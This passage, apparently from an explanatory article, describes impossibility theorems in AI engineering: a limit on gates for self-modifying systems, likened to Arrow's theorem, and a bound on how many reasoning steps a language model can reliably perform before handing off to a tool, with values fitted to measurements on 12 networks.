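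With other theorems, the engineer can choose which condition to give up. Scrivens compares the limit on self-modification gates to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting system can satisfy a set of individually reasonable conditions all at once. An operator who stops after a fixed number of changes no longer needs unbounded progress and can calculate how many changes a given risk budget allows.

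Guo's main example is a limit on how many reasoning steps a language model can reliably perform before it should hand the task to an external tool. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how this number grows with the network's depth and width. The values an engineer would use, such as 24 steps for GPT-2 Medium and 30 for Llama-2 13B, come from a formula fitted to measurements on 12 networks.
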